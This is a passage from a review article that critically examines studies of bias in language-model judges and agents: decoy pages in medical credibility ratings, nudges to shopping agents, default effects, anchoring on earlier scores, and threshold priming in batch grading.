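The 27 comparisons are also far from independent, because all nine models read the same pages. Each question had only four targets, so one unusual target could shift several models' results in the same direction.

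### Duplicated rows

The table's second row omits Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet because their printed figures are suspect. In the session results, Claude 3 Haiku's target and decoy figures are the same as Llama 3 70B's. Claude 3 Sonnet's session figures match Llama 3 70B's single-query figures. Two models are unlikely to share a whole row of means and standard deviations by coincidence.

The t values (the test statistics) point to the Claude rows as the faulty ones, because they do not fit the means printed beside them. A t value is the difference between two means divided by its standard error. For two groups of equal size n, with a difference d and a standard deviation s in both,

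t = d / (s√(2/n))

Any three of these quantities determine the fourth. A mistake in copying figures between tables would explain the duplicates, in which case the t values may still be right. But without the missing means, we can't check the direction or size of the effect in those two models. Leaving the two models out hardly changes the balance of rises and falls, so the main pattern does not depend on the error.

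The paper gives 45 runs for every model, which at four queries per run makes 180 ratings in each group. The same formula can be used to check that number. A difference of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a t value of 4.74, for example, implies about 180 ratings in each group. The printed results for the Llama and OpenAI models imply roughly that many, but most of the Claude rows imply only about 60, or 15 runs. If the Claude models did run fewer times, their tests were less likely to detect a small shift.

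No corrected version seems to exist. In January 2026 the preprint's page still listed only the original version from 23 November 2024. Liu's CV, last updated around January 2025, lists the paper as under review. The 2026 review article *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* still cites the preprint.

### The comparison with people

The claim that decoys affect models more widely than people rests on two tests that differed in how much of the decoy each group saw. People had to choose three of the ten results to read for each query, so they could skip the decoy or see only its title and snippet. The models received the decoy's full text every time. The average effect could therefore be weaker in people because fewer of them read the decoy.

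Liu and He tried to deal with this by looking separately at participants who clicked on the decoy first. The human effects appear only in subgroups of this kind, and this one has no proper control. Nobody in the control groups could click on a decoy, so the figures printed as this subgroup's control come from all control participants. People who open an obviously false page first may differ from the rest, for example by being more curious about odd claims or by clicking on whatever is at the top. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but it does not make this subgroup comparable to the control participants.

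On one of the three questions, participants without prior knowledge rated the target significantly lower when the decoy was there. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), which Liu co-authored, had suggested the opposite. It analysed logs of 841 search sessions and found that documents with a decoy nearby got more clicks and higher usefulness ratings. In one of its three datasets, users who knew less about the topic gave the target higher usefulness ratings. The two results can both be true, because the 2024 study measured usefulness rather than credibility and did not use random assignment, but they give no consistent picture of who is vulnerable to decoys.

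Liu and He note that people's ratings varied more than the models' did, so the experiment was also more likely to detect an effect of a given size in a model. If a model's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4 points and people's had one of 1.2, then with 180 ratings per group, a shift of about 0.08 points would be significant in the model, but people's ratings would have to shift by about 0.25. The decoy could therefore shift both sets of ratings equally but have a significant effect only in the model. Comparing their vulnerability requires comparing the sizes of the shifts, with their margins of error, rather than the number of significant results.

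The repeated runs add to this problem. Running the same prompt 45 times shows how much a model's answer varies on those texts, but not how the model would respond to other pages. The t-tests treat the runs as independent observations, which makes a result about four targets look like a result about medical misinformation in general. An analysis that treated each page as one observation would have far less data and would probably find fewer significant effects in both directions.

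People and models also saw different material. Liu and He created the contrast between target and decoy by editing titles and snippets, and left the main content of the pages unchanged. The models received titles and full texts, so they apparently never saw the edited snippets, with their trial numbers and medical centres. This may be why the decoy did not always work as planned. GPT-4o rated the hydroxychloroquine decoy as more believable than the target.

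### Whether the false page was a decoy

Strictly, a decoy is clearly worse than only one of its rivals, as nurse C was. The medical experiment asked only about credibility, and an obviously false page is less credible than both the target and the correct page. Liu and He relied on the shared subject to link the decoy more closely to the target. That may work, since people and models seem to compare similar things more readily. But when Valkanova and Yordanov tested decoys that were worse than both other candidates, the decoys had little influence on the choice.

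Contrast is a simpler explanation for the rises. A mediocre essay looks better after a terrible one, whatever the two are about, and a judge that rates three pages together may spread its marks across the scale. An obviously false page would then get the lowest mark and raise the marks of the other two. If so, the correct page's rating should rise too, unless it is already near the maximum of 5. The test for a decoy effect used only the target's ratings, so it cannot show whether the target gained on the correct page or both rose together.

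The difference matters when a system filters pages by rating. If the system shows users the highest-rated page, raising every page's rating by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. If it instead removes every page rated below 3, a page of misinformation that rises from 2.8 to 3.1 gets through, whether or not the correct page's rating also rose.

The control page was a random article, usually credible but less relevant to the query. The decoy that replaced it was false, covered the same subject as the target, and was a different piece of writing, so any of these differences could have changed the target's rating. The Llama models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini also wrongly gave random articles low ratings, perhaps because they rated relevance rather than credibility despite the instruction. For these models, the difference between control and decoy was smaller than planned. Adding a false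 page on an unrelated subject, and a page on the target's subject that was as credible as the target, would have separated the effect of falsity from that of similarity.

### What session memory may have added

With session memory, the two conditions differed in the pages the model had already rated as well as in the page beside the target. For example, if a model rates correct pages 5, targets 2, random articles 4 and decoys 1, its earlier ratings by the fourth query average about 3.7 in the control condition. They average about 2.7 in the decoy condition, because it has already rated three decoys. If a run of bad pages makes a model rate the next one higher, the fourth target will get a higher rating in the decoy condition even if the decoy beside it has no influence.

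*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), an earlier paper that Liu also co-wrote, gives reason to expect this. It had models rate the relevance of documents in batches. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave later documents lower scores when the earlier ones had been highly relevant, and higher scores when they had not. The paper calls this threshold priming, because the first documents seem to set the standard for the rest. Llama 2 70B was less affected and showed no significant difference on seven topics.

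Threshold priming would explain why rises were the main pattern with session memory but not without it. This is an inference, however, and memory could also have strengthened the decoy's effect in some other way. The first query of each session offers a check, because the model has no earlier ratings at that point. Rises caused by priming should appear only on later queries, while rises caused by the decoy beside the target should appear on the first query too.

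Newer models still react to their own earlier verdicts. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments on computer code, forum comments and meals. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both newer than any model in the medical experiment. Each item appeared either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The most common answer to an item changed in 15% of comparisons overall. The rate was 6% for meals, 11% for forum comments and 29% for code. Five earlier judgments had about as much influence as 50, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items that a model had answered inconsistently in new conversations.

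The direction of that shift is doubtful. Temkit describes it as a drift toward "no", but under the paper's formula, the printed scores for all three kinds of history mean a drift toward "yes". Measurements of the answer probabilities in two small models also suggest a drift toward "yes". The finding that history changes verdicts does not depend on the direction. Temkit advises judging each item in a new conversation, which costs more than judging many items in one.

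Carry-over between judgments is not inevitable. When Rajput and colleagues put up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions into the same call to Jev, the average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.001. Added questions thus had almost no effect on Jev, although it reacted to every added option. But unlike the models in the medical experiment, Jev did not see a record of past answers.

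### Evidence from later models

Nobody appears to have rerun the medical experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The original models had to give their ratings immediately, without explanation, whereas many current models reason before they answer. Reasoning first might help them judge each page on its own merits, although Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov found that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce sensitivity to context in product choices.

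Two papers from 2026 show that surrounding text still affects newer judges, though neither used decoys. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) asked five models whether they accepted true and false statements about wind energy, with or without passages on other subjects in the prompt. The passages neither contained the false claims nor gave evidence about them. All five models accepted false claims more often when the passages were included, and the increase was about 14 percentage points larger than for true statements. Part of that gap may arise because the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements without the passages, which left less room for an increase.

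*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) studied models that rate the answers of AI agents working in groups. When judges also saw material from an agent's peers, some raised their rating of an identical answer and others lowered it. The direction of the effect also varied between models in the medical experiment. An average across models is therefore misleading, and a company that uses one judge needs to know which way that judge's ratings shift.

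Liu and He's data show that in several models from 2024, a page's credibility rating depended on the other pages and ratings in view. With session memory, an obviously false page raised the rating of a subtler false page more often than it lowered it. The data do not establish that models are more vulnerable than people, that the cause was a decoy effect in the strict sense, or that current models behave the same way. The case for audits is stronger than the specific claim about decoys, because a filter's operator would want to know about any shift of this kind, and just keeping earlier ratings in the prompt changed the result.

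## Other experiments run on both people and models

Only an experiment that gives people and models the same task can show whether a model's bias matches the human one in size and direction. Liu and He's comparison did not do this, because people could skip the decoy page and the models could not. Other researchers have compared people and models as shoppers, players of a points game and appeal judges. In these experiments, models usually reacted more than people to ratings, prices and default options, but often less to a decoy or a sympathetic defendant.

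### Shopping agents on altered web pages

ABxLab edits web pages before they reach an AI shopping agent, so researchers can change a price or add a sentence without changing the rest of the page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 17 models. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and was told to put the best one in the cart. In some trials, one page included a nudge, a short sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made 50 decisions each, choosing between the same 50 pairs of products with the same nudges.

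The table shows how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points. A few nudges, such as a notice that a newer version exists, were unfavourable and count as nudges toward the other product.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
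| o4-mini | +11.1 | +81.2 | +12.4 | +8.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | +64.7 | +30.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

Among people, only the reaction to nudges was statistically significant. Sixteen of the 17 models reacted more to ratings than people did, but nine reacted less to nudges, so the results do not fully support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents exceed human susceptibility on every dimension they measured. The largest nudge effects, such as 62 points for GPT-4o and 57 for GPT-4.1, come from a version of the task in which both products had the same rating and price. No people took part in that version, and they too might have picked the best seller with so little else to go on.

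The small average effects in people can also be misleading. If one shopper always buys the cheaper product and another always buys the more expensive one, price seems to have no effect on average, even though it decides both choices. A single model has no such mix of preferences to average out. Thirty people are also too few to establish that the true effect is close to zero when the measured effect is 5 points.

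Whether the agents' reactions are biases depends on the cue. An agent that has to find the best product, and knows nothing else about the buyer, has good reason to use ratings but not the order in which it viewed the products. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it had viewed first. When the two ratings were equal, order had a significant effect on 13 of the 17 models, most of which favoured the product they had viewed second. The agents also responded to which product was cheaper, but hardly at all to how much cheaper it was.

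Some of this sensitivity seems to arise because the instructions don't state the user's preferences. In a further test with six of the models, a note that the user did not trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of nudges, while a note that the user valued them made the agents follow the nudge almost every time.

### A game in which information costs points

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapts a game that other researchers had already run with people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding up to ten of each kind of prize. The player knows what each prize is worth but must spend points, usually 2, each time they reveal how many of one prize a basket holds. If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B is worth 20, a basket with six As and four Bs is worth 6 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 140 points. A player who revealed three numbers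 at 2 points each before choosing that basket keeps 134.

In one version, the game offered the basket with the most prizes in total as a default. People ended up with that basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it practically every time when it was offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it around 90% of the time, close to the rate for people.

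The models that always took the default were oversensitive to it compared with people, but they also scored higher. They earned about 180 points per game, compared with 175 for people and 184 for ideal play. The default helped GPT-4o mini the most. Without it, the model spent far too many points on information and earned 143, less than the 150 expected from random choice. With it, the model also reached 180.

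Another nudge did harm. At the start of some games, a message suggested a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the eight models between 62% and 99%. All the models earned less than people in these games. GPT-4o, which had matched people at 171 points without a suggestion, earned less than 160 with one. The paper's title is too sweeping, though, because two models were less swayed than people when the suggestion came after the player had chosen. People then switched to the suggested basket 34% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 13% and o3-mini 15%.

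Cherep and colleagues also tried to make the models play more like people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how much information most models gathered. Adding 12 games played by people to the prompt worked better for some models. They measured the remaining gap by comparing the distributions of how many numbers people and models revealed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the game with defaults, GPT-4o's gap fell from above 0.7 to 0.34 or less. But neither method removed the models' oversensitivity to nudges, so a model can search for information much as people do and still be easier to influence.

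### The price of a seller's cue

Choice rates have a ceiling. If two nudges each win every time, the rates cannot show which is stronger. In an audit published in October 2026, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, instead measured how much more a product could cost before a model stopped preferring it. The calculation works as follows:

1. Take two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add the cue, a single sentence, to one of them.
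2. Ask the model many times which product it recommends. Put the cue on each product equally often, and show the product with the cue first in half of the trials.
3. Raise that product's price by 2%, then 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, and repeat the questions at each level.
4. Find the two neighbouring levels between which the product's share of recommendations falls below 50%.
5. Draw a straight line between those two points and read off where it crosses 50%. That premium is the cue's price-equivalent.

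Suppose the product is chosen 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 30% of the time at an 18% premium. Its share falls 30 points over that range and reaches 50% after the first 10, so linear interpolation puts the 50% point a third of the way from 12% to 18%, at 14%. On a $100 product, the cue is worth $14 to the seller.

These are some of the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

| Sentence added | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
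|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral fact about the serial number | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

The last sentence was paired with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other product. The two sentences state the same fact, so preferring one is a clear framing bias. The best-seller claim is harder to classify, because popularity may be some evidence of quality. The choice rates also rank the effects in the wrong order of strength, since they put the stock warning ahead of the framing even though the warning could offset far less money.

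A price-equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on the cue. In the simplest model of the choice, the cue adds a pull δ and each percentage point of extra price takes away λ. The product's share falls to 50% when the two cancel, so the premium g* satisfies

δ − λg* = 0, or g* = δ/λ

A weak cue can therefore have a high price-equivalent if price barely affects the model's choices. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Amazon's Nova Micro still recommended it 44% of the time. When the more expensive product carried the best-seller claim, the model preferred it even at more than double the price. That result is due more to the model's weak response to price than to the strength of the claim.

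Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, the decision model from the earlier choice experiments. An endorsement by "audio experts" had a price-equivalent of 1.5% for Jev and 19.8% for GPT-4o, and the framing that changed GPT-4o's choices had no effect on Jev's. Passing the product details as structured data instead of plain text raised the price-equivalent of the best-seller claim from 2.0% to 10.8%, so a price-equivalent measured in one format may not hold in another.

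The audit had no human participants, so it cannot establish whether people would pay more or less for the same cues. In ABxLab, a nudge affected people's choices about as much as a lower price did (9.9 points against 9.4), while for GPT-5 a lower price had nearly twice the effect of a nudge (24.5 against 13.4). Measured in money, people might therefore be more susceptible than GPT-5, even though nudges changed GPT-5's choices more often. The human price effect is too uncertain to settle this, but the figures show that a comparison can reverse when the unit changes.

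### Decoys and defaults in new and familiar tasks

Models may also reproduce a human bias because their training data describes it. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by using newly written decoy tests to compare people with their "digital twins". A twin is a language model, here GPT-4.1, that receives one person's answers to more than 500 questions and answers new questions in that person's place.

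In the decoy tests, 501 people and their twins made three hypothetical purchases, choosing among printers, televisions or telephone plans. One choice had two options, one added a decoy, and one added an extreme option that made another option a compromise. People showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed the compromise effect overall, though people who took longer to choose did. The twins chose the compromise option significantly less often when the extreme option was present. A bias isn't needed to explain this drop, since a new option normally takes some choices from the others.

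The twins' lack of an attraction effect does not overturn the decoy effects that Valkanova and Yordanov found when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters. The twins chose the target far more often overall than people did, so a decoy had little room to raise the target's share. The twins were also imitating people, whereas an LLM judge applies criteria to a list.

Peng and colleagues then tested default effects with 600 people and their twins. One task reused the text of a well-known experiment on organ donation, in which people were more likely to be donors if they had to opt out than if they had to opt in. In the new test, the default made no significant difference to people but a large one to the twins. When donation was the default, 88% of the twins remained donors, compared with 61% of people. The other task used a published scenario about green energy with new company names. In that task,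 the default had a clear effect on people but no significant effect on the twins.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the organ-donation study is well represented in the model's training data. If so, the twins repeated a famous result that the human participants did not show. The two tasks also differ in subject, so comparing them does not prove this explanation. But a test on misinformation gave a similar result. Reminders to think about accuracy made the twins better at choosing true headlines over false ones to share, as earlier research would predict, while 1,003 people shown the same entertainment headlines did not reliably improve.

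In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 1,648 people showed framing effects and a preference for the status quo. Models asked to predict their choices reproduced both biases, and GPT-4 models matched people better than GPT-5 did. A model could predict these choices accurately without showing the same biases in its own judgments.

### Federal judges and a war-crimes appeal

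Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, reran an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had conducted with 31 US federal judges and later with law students. Each participant decided an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The legal question was whether a person who aids an army must direct that aid specifically at its crimes to be convicted. The experiment varied the precedent on this question, which favoured either upholding or overturning the conviction. It also varied the defendant, who either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal. The defendant's later conduct has little bearing on the legal question, although a judge might treat remorse as a clue to intent.

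The judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and they showed no reliable response to precedent. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o was instead 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured overturning it, and sympathy made no significant difference. The law students behaved much like GPT-4o. The judges and GPT-4o differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured upholding the conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, and the judges 40% of the time. Telling GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy, and instructing it to do the same, did not make sympathy affect its decisions.

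Posner and Saran repeated the test on six other models, most of them newer, at two settings for randomness. The results were less tidy:

- Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings.
- GPT-4.1 did so at the higher setting only. At the lower one, it tended to decide against the precedent.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at the lower setting and neither defendant at the higher one.
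- Gemini 3 Pro, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect.

Newer models therefore showed no steady trend toward or away from the judges' behavior. Like GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro ignored sympathy, but its rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by an average of about 59 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

The length of the input also varied, because GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, while the other four models received the full documents. By Posner and Saran's own account, the subtle cues to sympathy were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. This counts against their suggestion that the summaries may have removed those cues. Reading hundreds more pages could still have changed how a model used the cues, so the experiment cannot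 separate the effect of the model from that of the input.

The human result also depends on the case. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, tested GPT-5 on a different experiment that was also run on judges. It involved a dispute in which Kansas law capped damages and Nebraska law did not. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decides like students, and few people think that students make better judges. This assumes that the professionals' greater skill shaped their decisions in this case, which is doubtful because three of the 31 judges voted to overturn the conviction although their written reasons supported upholding it. GPT-4o made no such mistake, though the judges had only an hour to decide. Part of the disagreement is also about the law, since some legal scholars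 want judges to apply rules strictly, while others value the freedom to depart from a rule that gives a bad result.

### How to use a human baseline

A human sample is most useful as a check on the test itself. If a decoy doesn't affect a model, the model may be resistant or the decoy may be badly made. People in the digital-twins study did react to the decoys, so those decoys were not badly made. A human sample can also expose a memorised result, as it probably did in the organ-donation task. An organisation that plans to replace human reviewers with a model also needs a human sample to find out whether the reviewers' or the model's judgments shift more on its own cases.

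An average shift is not enough for that last purpose, because people who shift in opposite directions can cancel each other out. A fair comparison would report how much individual people vary, test people and models in the same conditions, and use more than one unit of measurement.

The standard for a model's verdicts has to come from the task, not from human behaviour. It should specify which features the instructions make relevant and how much a change in them should change the verdict. If the order of two pages is irrelevant, the correct shift is zero, even if people show a shift of 4 points. In the points game, the models that accepted the default more often than people also earned more. In the war-crimes appeal, a model would have to give weight to a defendant's likeability to match the judges. An audit that varies only applicants' names should fail a model that discriminates as much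 as human recruiters do.

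## Earlier scores and labels in working evaluation systems

In the shopping experiments, the nudges came from sellers or from researchers playing sellers, but evaluation systems can also produce such cues unintentionally. When a writing tool sends an improved draft back to the judge, the prompt may still contain the previous draft's score. A cheap classifier may pass its label to a stronger model for a second opinion. To save money, an operator may put 30 items into one prompt, so the judge has already judged 29 when it reaches the last. Operators usually treat the new verdict as independent of the earlier ones.

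### A random score attached to a revised answer

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), at the messaging company Infobip, tested that assumption on eight models in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They studied a common loop in which a judge scores an answer from 0 to 5, accepts it if the score is 4 or above, and otherwise returns it for revision.

They set 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each. They asked for competent but unexceptional work, so that most answers would fall near the pass mark. The answers then stayed the same throughout, while the prompt took one of three forms:

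- no information about earlier attempts;
- a note that the answer was a revision;
- the same note with an attempt number and an earlier score, which they drew at random from 0 to 3.99.

Each model judged each answer 100 times in each form, at four settings for randomness. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. Since the earlier score had nothing to do with the answer, the average should have been the same in all three forms. The table compares prompts that included the earlier score with prompts without it.

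| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptances (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell reliably in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and neither of the two rises in acceptances is distinguishable from zero. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, acceptances fell by 22.29 percentage points, so the same answer would have been sent back for revision in about 22 more of every 100 judgments. In a real revision loop, the answer might then enter the next round with another failing score.

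The margins of error are wide (−1.14 to −0.25 for Claude) because Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated them from the 20 tasks, not the thousands of repeated calls. The effect was weakest in code review, at −0.05 points, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of task. Temkit, however, found that earlier verdicts affected judgments of code the most. One possible reason is that Temkit asked whether code was "production-ready", a vague standard on which five outside annotators often disagreed.

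### The size of the earlier score

In ordinary anchoring, a lower anchor produces a lower estimate. To test whether earlier scores work this way, Kapetanovic and colleagues took one creative-writing answer that had shown a strong effect in GPT-4.1 and attached an earlier score of 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. The average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score, and it varied little among the four earlier scores.

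GPT-4.1 can also return the probability of each digit it might write. With no metadata, the first digit of the score was 5 with 93% probability and 4 otherwise. With an earlier score in the prompt, it was almost always 4. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this response threshold-like because adding the metadata changes the verdict, while changing the earlier score's value has little further effect.

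The pattern does not hold for all of GPT-4.1's judgments. On a summarising task used to test remedies, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27. If the relationship is linear, the new score would be about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1 and about 4.2 after one of 3.9, and 4.2 is close to the score the answer received with no metadata. This looks like ordinary anchoring. Of three Llama models tested in the same way, only the smallest showed a threshold-like response, and it was weak.

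Every earlier score was below the pass mark, which implied that the answer had already failed once. GPT-4.1 may have reacted to the failure more than to the number. The prompts with a score also contained an attempt number, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that putting an irrelevant number in the same place would help to separate them. Earlier scores above 4 would show whether these judges can also be too generous.

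Among the 60 combinations of model and task with a starting average from 3 up to 4.5, scores fell in 50, and the average change was −0.23. High starting scores, which have more room to drop than to rise, therefore don't fully explain the fall.

### Wrong labels on real messages

In a further experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

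On the classifier's 222 errors, GPT-4.1 gave the right label in 48 cases when it saw no earlier label, but in only 25 when it saw the classifier's wrong label, a 48% drop in corrections. The revision note alone caused no such drop.

For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers replaced the label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 of those (10.18%). Its accuracy on all 219 messages fell from 76% to 68%.

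They also tried instructing GPT-4.1 to analyse the answer against each criterion before scoring it, and warning it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. Neither instruction reduced the effect on the summarising task, which involved a single answer.

| Instruction | Score with no metadata | Score with an earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
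| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The gap was larger with step-by-step analysis only because scores were higher when there was no metadata. When the judge saw an earlier score, it rated the answer no higher than it had with no instruction. The warning stopped the new score from following the earlier one, so an earlier 1 and an earlier 3.9 had the same effect, but either one still lowered the answer's score by almost half a point.

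The warning worked better on the messages. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed at 74% when the model was given the substituted wrong labels, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments flipped to the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis had no clear benefit there, and 20 of 149 correct judgments flipped.

On the classifier's errors, including a wrong label in the prompt still lowered the correction rate under both instructions, from 30% to 23% with the warning and from 37% to 23% with step-by-step analysis. But 23% is twice GPT-4.1's rate with a wrong label and no instruction. Leaving the earlier label out of the prompt is simpler, and with step-by-step analysis it gave the highest correction rate, 37%.

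### Threshold priming in batches

When a judge reads many items in one prompt, the earlier items can influence how it grades later ones, even if it sees no written scores. One example is threshold priming, which may explain part of the medical web-page results. Scholer and colleagues found this effect in people in 2013. Assessors who began with documents of low relevance graded later ones more generously.

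*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* adapted the idea for models, using ten search queries such as how long a flea's life cycle lasts. Each batch opened with four or eight documents that human assessors had graded either all 0 (irrelevant) or all 3 (a full answer). The four or eight documents that followed were the same in both cases, and all had a human grade of 2. In batches with four opening and four later documents, GPT-4 gave the later ones an average grade of about 1.7 after irrelevant documents and 1.1 after highly relevant ones.

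This shift runs in the opposite direction to the one at Infobip, where a low score attached to the same answer lowered the new score. Here, less relevant documents earlier in the batch raised later scores. The effect can also depend on the length of the batch. Llama 2 70B showed the usual priming when four documents were followed by four more, but with eight followed by eight, it gave slightly higher grades after highly relevant documents.

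The previous verdict also affects newer judges. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, repeated in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Even an unbiased judge could show up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap, because accepting one good proposal leaves the other 29 slightly weaker on average. But the effect remained in all three judges when a statistical model accounted for each proposal's quality. In Claude, it extended to the previous three verdicts.

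The usual precaution is to shuffle the order many times and average the results. Li and Ding prove that this finds the best single item under mild conditions, but it can mislead when comparing two groups. In their model, quality sets the log-odds of acceptance. If every proposal in one group has log-odds of 1, and another group is split evenly between −1 and 3, the groups have equal average quality but acceptance rates of 73% and 61%. More shuffling will not close this gap, so they recommend estimating quality from the fitted model instead of comparing acceptance rates.

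Combining several criteria in one prompt can also worsen judgments, even when there is only one item to judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more lenient.

### Giving the judge a personality

Psychologists have linked some personality traits, such as openness, to weaker cognitive biases. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to reduce threshold priming by telling the judge to imitate a person with a given trait. They wrote ten personas, one high and one low in each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They tested these on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, with 49 search queries and eight combinations of batch length and document grade. They counted a persona as successful in a combination if it narrowed the gap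 between grades given after relevant documents and grades given after irrelevant ones, compared with using no persona.

The low-neuroticism and low-conscientiousness personas each succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases across the three models. No persona was best for every model. The high-agreeableness persona succeeded in all 16 cases with the Llama models but in none of the eight with GPT-3.5.

These counts are weak evidence for the remedy. They leave out how much the gap shrank, and a persona with no effect would appear to succeed about half the time. A smaller gap also does not mean the grades are accurate, since a judge that gave every document a 2 would show no priming. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy.

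*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, had five models grade documents one at a time and compared the grades with human labels. Low agreeableness improved agreement with the labels in every model, while high agreeableness and high openness rarely beat the default. The earlier priming results were almost the reverse. Low agreeableness reduced priming in only two of eight combinations with Llama 3 70B and none with GPT-3.5, while high agreeableness and high openness reduced it in all eight with Llama 3 70B. An operator who chose a persona to reduce priming could therefore end up with less accurate grades.

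### When an earlier score is evidence

An earlier score can be useful evidence, so a judge that takes it into account is not necessarily making a mistake. An examiner who learns that a competent colleague gave an essay 3 out of 5 has learned something about the essay. Suppose that the judge's own reading, x, and the earlier score, p, both measure quality with independent errors, whose variances are s²ₓ and s²ₚ. The most accurate weighted average is

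estimate = w·p + (1 − w)·x, where w = s²ₓ / (s²ₓ + s²ₚ)

If the earlier score and the judge's own score are equally reliable, each should get half the weight, which halves the error variance. The less reliable the earlier score is, the less weight it should get, and a random score should get none. If an answer deserves a 4 and the judge gives half the weight to a random score that averages 2, the verdict averages 3.

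Randomising the earlier score shows whether a shift in the verdict is an error, because a random score carries no information about the answer. Any systematic shift it causes makes the verdict less accurate or, at best, happens to cancel another bias. The shifts that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured are therefore errors in the verdicts, but not necessarily errors of reasoning. The prompt presented the random score as real, and a careful person might have trusted it too.

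The test also does not show whether real earlier scores do more good than harm. In the industry experiment, GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels, although the classifier had been right about half the time. If GPT-4.1 had seen the classifier's actual labels, the wrong ones would have led it to correct 23 fewer of the classifier's errors. But GPT-4.1 had also misjudged 52 of the messages that the classifier got right. If the correct labels had prevented more than 23 of these mistakes without causing new ones, showing the labels would have improved accuracy overall.

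Other work suggests that relevant context can help:

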